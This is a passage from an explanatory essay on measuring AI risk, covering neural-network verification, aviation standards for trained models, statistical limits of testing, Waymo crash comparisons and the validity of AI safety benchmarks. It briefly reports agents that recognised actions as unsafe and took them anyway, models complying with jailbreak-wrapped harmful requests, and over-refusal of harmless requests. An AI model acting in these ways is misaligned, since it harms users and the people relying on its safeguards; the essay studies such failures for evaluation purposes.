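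A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. α,β-CROWN gave one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed solver gave 94. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network can behave slightly differently when it runs than it does in the proof. The organisers changed their rules for borderline counterexamples in 2026 for this reason, and they concede that the new rules are a compromise. They eventually want to require solvers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

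### Where aviation draws the line

Aviation regulators and manufacturers have had to decide how much of this evidence is enough. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the first standard for trained models in aircraft and air traffic control, ARP6983/ED-324. The draft they presented in August 2025 covered only models that learn from labelled examples in advance and do not change in service. It went no higher than assurance level C, which excludes models whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It also did not cover information security or human factors.

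The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026 but missed that date. Its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, should follow in June 2027. The level C limit is unlikely to change in the first edition. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, report that the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. Because the limit depends on the possible harm, it would exclude a network whose failure could bring down an aircraft, even if a hundred of the network's properties had been proven.

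EASA says its proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply these general rules to particular areas of aviation.

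In June 2026 the agency also released a draft of its third concept paper, which is non-binding guidance. EASA (2026) says it extends the earlier guidance to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of knowledge) and to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The consultation ended on 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters, EASA treats a precise description of the conditions a system can handle as a "proxy" for traceability. With such a description, an investigator could establish that the camera model was working in the kind of light its developer had declared, but this would not explain why the model detected no smoke.

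The FAA has mostly worked from individual projects. One is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of a slower algorithm. It is level D software, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network had to meet the usual requirements even though it is a small part of a larger system.

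What regulators ask of trained models supports premise 2, that evidence about these models has to come mainly from measuring their behaviour. The FAA has told manufacturers that it expects requirements for characteristics such as a model's precision, its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, along with evidence that the deployed model meets them. EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than on old. DO-178C contains no comparable demand for measured performance. Regulators add these demands for trained models because records of design and code are no longer sufficient evidence.

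Work on level A, the highest level, has begun. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a US research report, explores how one might argue that a level A system is safe, using a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway as its worked example.

### What makes a case simple

ACAS Xu and the altitude function suggest four conditions that would put a model among NIST's "simplest of cases".

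- **Few inputs.** A handful of numbers vary, each within a known range, so that a solver or a very dense set of tests can cover the range.
- **A frozen model.** The parameters stay fixed after approval, so the evidence continues to apply to the version in use.
- **A complete specification.** For every input, people can say which outputs are acceptable. Both examples have this because the network stands in for something that already existed, a table in one case and an algorithm in the other.
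- **A fallback.** If the model fails, a person or a conventional program can prevent the harm.

Unlike the other conditions, the fallback reduces what the developer has to show about the model rather than making the model easier to check. The developer can then apply the ordinary chain of requirements, code and tests to the fallback. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the model during operation and hands control to a trusted alternative when necessary. In the cargo hold, the team could keep the two old smoke detectors and release gas if either they or the camera model detected smoke. Missed fires would then be no more likely than before, but false alarms would be more likely, because nothing overrules the camera model when it mistakes mist for smoke. A fallback therefore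 needs an analysis of each way the model can fail.

An image classifier reliably meets one of the four conditions, since its owner can freeze it. It has many inputs, and the largest network in the 2026 competition takes 150,528 numbers for each photograph. Whether it has a fallback depends on its use. The main obstacle is the specification, because nobody can define "dog" in terms of pixels. Researchers instead prove something narrower, that the classifier still gives the right label if no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

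Ladner and colleagues give results for a classifier trained specifically to make such proofs easier. It sorts small photographs into ten categories and labels 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of them, a solver proved that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range would not lead to a wrong label. For another 6.6%, the solver ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. With changes of up to 8/255, a version trained for that harder task had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a proven accuracy of 35.5%. These guarantees are useful against someone who tampers with pictures, but each covers only small changes to a single test photograph whose label people already know, not new photographs.

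A language model is less simple. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and many real prompts are thousands of tokens long. A developer can freeze the parameters, but a company that rents access to someone else's model may not control when they change. A person who reads each draft before it goes out provides a fallback, but the fallback is much weaker when the model acts by itself. No one can write a specification that lists every acceptable answer to "my chest feels tight, what should I do?"

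Researchers have proved properties of systems that process language, but they had to shrink the problem considerably. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns questions to chatbots, such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and requests for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A separate network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the sentence into one of two classes. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked solvers to prove that the small network assigns every point in the box to the right class. A proof therefore covers only the small network's behavior inside that box. It does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may land outside the box.

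Such a classifier could still be a useful and well-documented filter in front of a chatbot. Developers can often separate out simple parts like this. For example, a conventional program can check that a language model's answer is a valid date, or block any payment above a limit, and its documentation can meet the old standard. For whatever the filter lets through, the developer has to run the model on a sample of cases, count the failures, and use that count to estimate how often the model will fail on cases nobody has tried.

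## Estimating risk as probability and severity

To turn a count of failures into an estimate of risk, a developer also needs a defined event, the number of exposures (occasions on which the event could happen), the uncertainty in the failure probability, and a justified scale for how bad the event is. A common way to combine these is:

expected harm = sum over all events of (exposures × probability of failure × severity)

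NIST's definition of risk allows this formula but does not require it.

Suppose the event is that the clinic's message sorter marks an urgent message as routine. If 3,000 messages arrive each day and 5% are urgent, there are 150 exposures a day. The model missed 5 of the 50 urgent messages in the test, which suggests 15 missed messages a day. But because 50 is a small sample, the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 22% at 95% confidence, or between 5 and 33 messages a day. The test doesn't measure how much harm a missed message causes, so evidence about severity has to come from elsewhere.

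The number of exposures is often unknown. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents with autonomous vehicles by the miles that companies report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and arrives at 1.67 incidents per million miles. Its mileage data start in December 2020, so a rate based on them cannot include the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. Similarly, someone who collects reports of harmful chatbot answers cannot calculate how often they occur if the company does not publish how many answers the chatbot gave.

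### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 prompts and finds no harmful answers. The failure rate may still be above zero. If the prompts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance that *n* prompts cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

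(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

For 10,000 clean prompts, the bound is 0.03%. If the product answers 100 million prompts a day, the test can't rule out as many as 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean prompts, three days' worth of traffic, and would have to grade every answer.

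Even these figures are optimistic. Ten thousand prompts that reword 100 originals contain less information than 10,000 independent ones, and a grader who notices only half the failures doubles the bound. The prompts must also resemble the ones real users send.

The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is far harder to demonstrate, because it would require three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies day and night would still take about 342 years.

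### The same limit for conventional software

Two papers from 1993 showed that this limit also applies to conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so testers with one copy could expect to wait 1.1 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies, they could expect to wait 114 years.

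Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is the reliability growth model, which projects a program's future failure rate from how much each fix improves it. For one program with six recorded fixes, the projected failure rate reached the target only after 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in the best-known experiment, which ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same problem may arise when a developer uses one AI model to check another, since models trained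 on similar data may make similar mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident an observer should be after a long period without failures. For an observer with no prior opinion about the system, they derived:

P(no failure in the next *t* hours | no failure in *t*₀ hours) = *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a billion hours without a failure gives only even odds of another billion without one. Anyone who wants more confidence than that from less testing must already have strong reasons to trust the system.

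In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic message was still valid. They denied having set a fixed limit for all systems, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what a test can support depends on the system and the budget. They added that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that judges the results are correct. This doubt applies strongly to language models, because a developer can run millions of prompts in parallel but can't easily tell which answers were bad.

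Conventional software has one advantage over trained models. Rushby argued that evidence of careful development can raise the probability that a program has no faults at all. An image classifier that mislabels 16.5% of its test pictures has faults, however carefully its developers built it, so confidence in it has to rest mainly on its observed failure rate. Many trained models have much easier targets, however. If a failure rate of one in a thousand is acceptable, 3,000 prompts without a failure are enough.

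### Pass rates, severity and exposure

Most AI safety benchmarks report little beyond a failure rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those justify the distinction, for example with earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 use their developers' judgement or labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

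A severity scale needs justification because its weights can decide which system looks safer. In a trial benchmark on mental health, Yu and colleagues took four levels, numbered 0 to 3, from a clinical assessment and asked experts how much each should count. The resulting weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one chatbot has 60 failures at level 1 and another has 10 at level 3. Adding up the level numbers gives scores of 60 and 30, so the first chatbot looks worse, but the experts' weights give scores of 6 and 10, so the second does.

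Yu and colleagues also propose weighting failures by how common each kind of request is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply this to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below shows the recalculated products.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Published product | Recalculated product |
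|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

Two of the published products, for violence and sexual content, do not match the figures they are calculated from. They would match if the two categories' shares of real requests were swapped, so the error could be in either the shares or the products. The published products make violence about ten times as frequent as sexual content, but recalculating them reverses the ranking and makes sexual content about six times as frequent as violence. The main point still holds, because the recalculated products differ by a factor of about 800 even though the refusal rates all look high.

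The products estimate how often the model answers a request in a sensitive category, which still doesn't measure harm, because many such answers are harmless. A model that responds to a message about self-harm with sympathy and a helpline number has not refused, and refusing might have been worse. Someone may ask for a violent scene in a novel, get it, and hurt nobody. The formula also leaves out severity, and it applies refusal rates from benchmark prompts to real requests, which may be milder or more cleverly worded.

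The trial benchmark includes severity, and its results show how strongly exposure can affect a comparison. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimate that the "potential-harm burden" of gpt-5.6-sol is about 14 times that of claude-sonnet-5, mainly because they assume that its platform reaches 59% of the teenagers concerned and the other platform reaches 3%. That ratio could help a regulator decide which product to examine first, but it is irrelevant to a parent choosing between the two chatbots. Yu and colleagues state that the burden is neither a probability of harm nor a count of people harmed.

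### Driverless cars as a counterexample

Driverless cars are the best evidence that people can estimate the risk of a complex AI system by observing it. A crash is a fairly clear event, companies can count miles, and human drivers provide a baseline.

This looked out of reach in 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive, using US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

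| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, if no such event happens | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for humans, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

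The top row uses the rule of three again. The bottom row also requires the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Waymo, which began as Google's project, has since put its cars on the road and counted their crashes. Waymo reports that by June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities, they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure corresponds to about 3 crashes where the human rate predicts about 58, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

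Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. At the national rate in the RAND study, 271 million miles would lead to about 3 deaths, so even a fleet with none could barely show that it was better than average.

### How the human baseline is built and disputed

Waymo builds its human baseline from police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The resulting human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower.

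The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Driverless-car companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. IIHS researchers therefore read the driverless-car reports and kept only crashes that, in their judgement, a reasonable person would have reported. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar rule and counted 26.8% of the reports as certainly or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If Waymo's count rose in that proportion, its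 advantage over human drivers would shrink from 68% to about 61%.

Results for single cities vary more. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the IIHS study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. All four cities together had only 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results can both be correct because they cover different events and years and use different baselines, so anyone who quotes one should say which event it counts.

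Severity is also hard to compare. Jang found that 28% of driverless-car crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human-driven crashes. But about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside to injure. Among those with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. In response to this kind of objection, Waymo says that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which occur whether or not anyone is inside, show a similar reduction.

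Jang found that towing is also a misleading sign of severity. Companies reported 791 crashes in which only their own car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Driverless cars are often stationary when someone hits them, so if towing depended only on damage, the other vehicle should need a tow more often. Jang attributes the difference to companies towing any car that cannot resume driving by itself, however light the damage.

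Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to the baseline itself, calling "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. The human average includes people who drive drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo can't use sober, attentive drivers as the baseline because there are no data on how many miles they drive. It can compare its cars with newer human-driven ones. In an insurance study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the vehicles explains little of the difference.

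*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that accounting for miles driven removes a central weakness of raw crash counts, but the comparison still depends on the benchmark, the location and the driving conditions. Still, none of these disputes comes close to cancelling the reduction in injury crashes, and researchers can download Waymo's crash list and mileage to repeat the calculation. Premise 3, that methods for measuring AI risk are not yet robust or verifiable, therefore looks too strong for injury crashes in these cities.

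Two features of the evidence limit what other developers can learn from it. Most of it was collected after the cars were on public roads, so it could not have justified their release. Waymo based that decision on a safety case and other tests. The record also combines many versions of the software. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only a long period without failures shows it did not. The 271 million miles are therefore good evidence about Waymo's record as an operator, but weaker evidence about a newly installed version.

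### Extrapolating to rare failures of language models

Tests before release are always much smaller than real use, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. A pass/fail test treats two queries alike if neither caused a failure, even if the chance of failure was one in a thousand for the first and one in a trillion for the second. A developer can calculate the chance of an exact sequence of words from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to produce it.

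The method tracks how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. It fits an extreme-value distribution, which engineers also use to predict record floods, and extends the trend to the number of queries expected in deployment. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in ten million, and the riskiest of 10,000 has one in a million. If the highest probability keeps rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 100 million queries will cause the behaviour one time in a hundred. A pass/fail test on the 10,000 queries would almost certainly not have detected the behaviour.

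This forecast improves on the rule of three, but it replaces missing data with assumptions. It assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested range. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to expect a model of software failures that is accurate at moderate failure rates to stay accurate at very low ones. The forecast also assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, which may stop being true when a product gains new users or tools. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges this assumption and suggests adding uncertainty estimates and revising the forecast as real use provides more evidence. A developer can also search directly for queries that cause a failure. Finding one shows that the failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

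### Events without a stable frequency

All these calculations assume that a failure has a fairly steady probability, which may not be true for misuse. Someone who wants a harmful answer chooses prompts deliberately, and once a prompt works, others can copy it. A failure that affects one conversation in a million one day could affect thousands of deliberate attempts the next, even though the model has not changed.

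Catastrophic events raise a different problem because there may be no past cases to count. Suppose experts think that a certain use of AI could kill a million people, but their estimates of the yearly probability range from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. The expected number of deaths then ranges from 100 to 0.1 a year. No feasible test would show which estimate is right, and a decision about that use of AI could depend on the answer.

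The sum also leaves out any event that nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks test for known and understood risks, while only 2 test for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

By 2011, engineers were already debating whether to assign probabilities to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that year that some practitioners they respected opposed it as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that a calculation can be useful because it shows how limited the grounds for confidence are. This is a good reply when the number expresses how little people know, but it is less convincing when someone presents a guess about an attacker's behaviour as a measured rate.

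A partial solution is to split the risk into factors and show which ones have data behind them. Yu and colleagues do this for a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text when users try to get around its safeguards:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Model complies with such a request | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that are such requests | 1% |
| Infringement leads to a legal claim | 0.2% |
| Queries per year on a medium-sized platform | 3.6 million |
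| Damages per claim | $31,591 |

Multiplying these factors gives 0.43 claims a year, at a cost of about $14,000. Only the compliance rate comes from a safety benchmark, HarmBench. The 1% comes from past conversations and covers all attempts to get around safeguards, not only those about copyright. It is also the factor most likely to rise sharply if a new way around safeguards spreads. Severity affects this estimate even more. At $2.9 million per claim, near the top of the range Yu and colleagues consider, the same 0.43 claims cost about $1.25 million a year.

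Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an order-of-magnitude illustration. They can make it because people often try to extract copyrighted text and courts assign a monetary value to the result. For a chatbot that might help someone make a biological weapon, a developer can measure how often the model complies with test requests, but has no comparable record for estimating how many people will try to make one, how many will succeed or how many deaths will result.

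## Whether a trustworthiness score measures trustworthiness

The 0.6% compliance rate in the copyright estimate is how often a model did what certain test prompts asked. Developers often report such rates under broader names, such as "safety" or "fairness", and readers then treat them as evidence about those properties. Construct validity is the degree to which this interpretation is justified. A test can have low construct validity even if it has thousands of items and a small margin of error.

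### From a loose idea to a number

Many US health systems use models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest need for care, but many of the models predict which patients will cost the most. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses this case to show how a measure can fail to capture what it is meant to measure. People with poor access to care cost less than equally ill people with good access, and only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have the same fault, because cost is a poor measure of need.

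Social scientists use the word "construct" for something nobody can observe directly, such as need. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a scheme from political science that separates four levels of measurement. They illustrate it with a test for chatbot answers that demean social groups.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the word | Text that demeans any group, in any sense |
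| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | Certain language patterns, such as likening women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals or objects |
| Instrument | The procedure that produces numbers | Annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts |
| Measurements | The numbers | For instance, 12 such patterns in 1,000 answers |

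Faults can arise between any two levels. If the definition omits slurs, the concept needs revision, whereas a bug that drops one of the counts from the total has to be fixed in the instrument. Separating the concept from the instrument lets people without technical training challenge the definition, which is hard when it exists only in code and annotators' instructions.

AI researchers often skip the second level. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes. Both start from a broad definition and go straight to collecting examples from paid online workers. The workers had to decide for themselves whether, say, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and may have reached different answers.

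### Evidence that a test measures its concept

Researchers can't check a stereotype score against a known standard, the way they could check a kitchen scale with a standard weight, so their evidence that the score measures stereotyping has to be indirect. They usually look for content, criterion, convergent and discriminant evidence.

Content evidence shows that a test covers the whole concept. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% reliable performance. None of it concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A high score on all these benchmarks would therefore be no evidence about loss of control.

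Criterion evidence links the score to an outcome outside the test that the concept should affect. The care-cost model fails on this evidence because Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. If the prediction measured need, their health should have been similar.

Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same concept. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two tests of whether models go along with harmful requests. In AgentHarm, a model acts as an agent and receives harmful multi-step tasks. The other test uses forbidden questions wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Rank correlation is +1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Across 19 models, it was +0.72 after adjusting for scores on two knowledge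 tests. This result is encouraging, but the plausible range ran from +0.17 to +0.97.

Discriminant evidence shows that a measure differs from measures of other concepts. In one question from BBQ, a test for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model.

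### How often benchmark developers check

Most of what is known about current practice comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each benchmark, the experts answered the same questions about what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its metric and the claims made for it.

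| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what it meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The experts judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of what they measured.

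The counts are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Only 8.1% of it concerns alignment, the category that includes concepts such as harmlessness, so it is better evidence about tests of ability than about tests of trustworthiness.

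*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the review in arguing that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. This goes too far, because the review recorded what papers reported, and a benchmark can measure its concept well even if its developers never showed that it does. Bean and colleagues themselves examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid for school mathematics. They added that scores have probably risen partly because test questions got into training data, and they asked for more clarity when people treat it as a test of general logical reasoning. The review does show that readers often can't tell from a benchmark's paper whether its score measures the concept it is named for.

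### Safety scores that follow general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for discriminant evidence that AI safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. If a safety benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as tests of knowledge and reasoning do, a better score may only mean that the model is more capable.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They took results from 12 ability benchmarks and rescaled each to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most:

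capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

Here *B*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled result of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and the *w*s are the weights. For chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of results. The final step was to calculate its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer.

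| Safety benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | +0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Freedom from stereotypes | +0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
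| WMDP, biology part | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the top three rows look much like further ability benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

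One of their cases shows how a metric can mix two properties. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. A common metric for this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), with lower scores better. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are:

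0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

The first model looks better because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Among chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores but only 0.20 with a metric that isolates calibration.

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure something else. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, and Ren and colleagues accept that a safety property that follows capability will probably improve as models do. But the correlation undermines a developer's claim to have done something specific for safety. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also produce one.

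The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but later work supports its main finding and complicates it. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with rankings on other benchmarks of the same kind. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests often disagreed, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

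The way a test is scored also mattered. In a statistical comparison of pairs of benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When the researchers only distinguished tests graded by a language model from all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted greater similarity. A "refusal" score may therefore partly reflect the grader's biases.

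Some measures did work as intended. Over-refusal benchmarks count how often a model refuses harmless requests, which a plain refusal test can't detect. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on over-refusal, as expected if some models are more cautious than others.

Tests for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, show how much can depend on a scoring rule. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records found). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

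F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Wang and colleagues point out that this beats five of the 21 real models they tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

They also found that R-Judge, AgentHarm and a third benchmark ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score but recognised only 4% of the harmless R-Judge records as harmless. The AgentHarm score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, not on whether it refuses, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that declines. Wang and colleagues don't count the disagreement against any of the three benchmarks, because judging records and acting are different tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, notes that in several of them agents recognised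 an action as unsafe and took it anyway. A buyer who wants to know how an agent will act should therefore not rely on a test of its judgement.

### Counting rules to measure explainability

NIST keeps a public catalogue called the Metrology Center, which sorts metrics and test methods by the trustworthiness properties in its framework. Anyone can propose an entry, and the review is public. NIST warns that a listing does not mean it has endorsed or validated the metric, or considers the metric suitable for any purpose.

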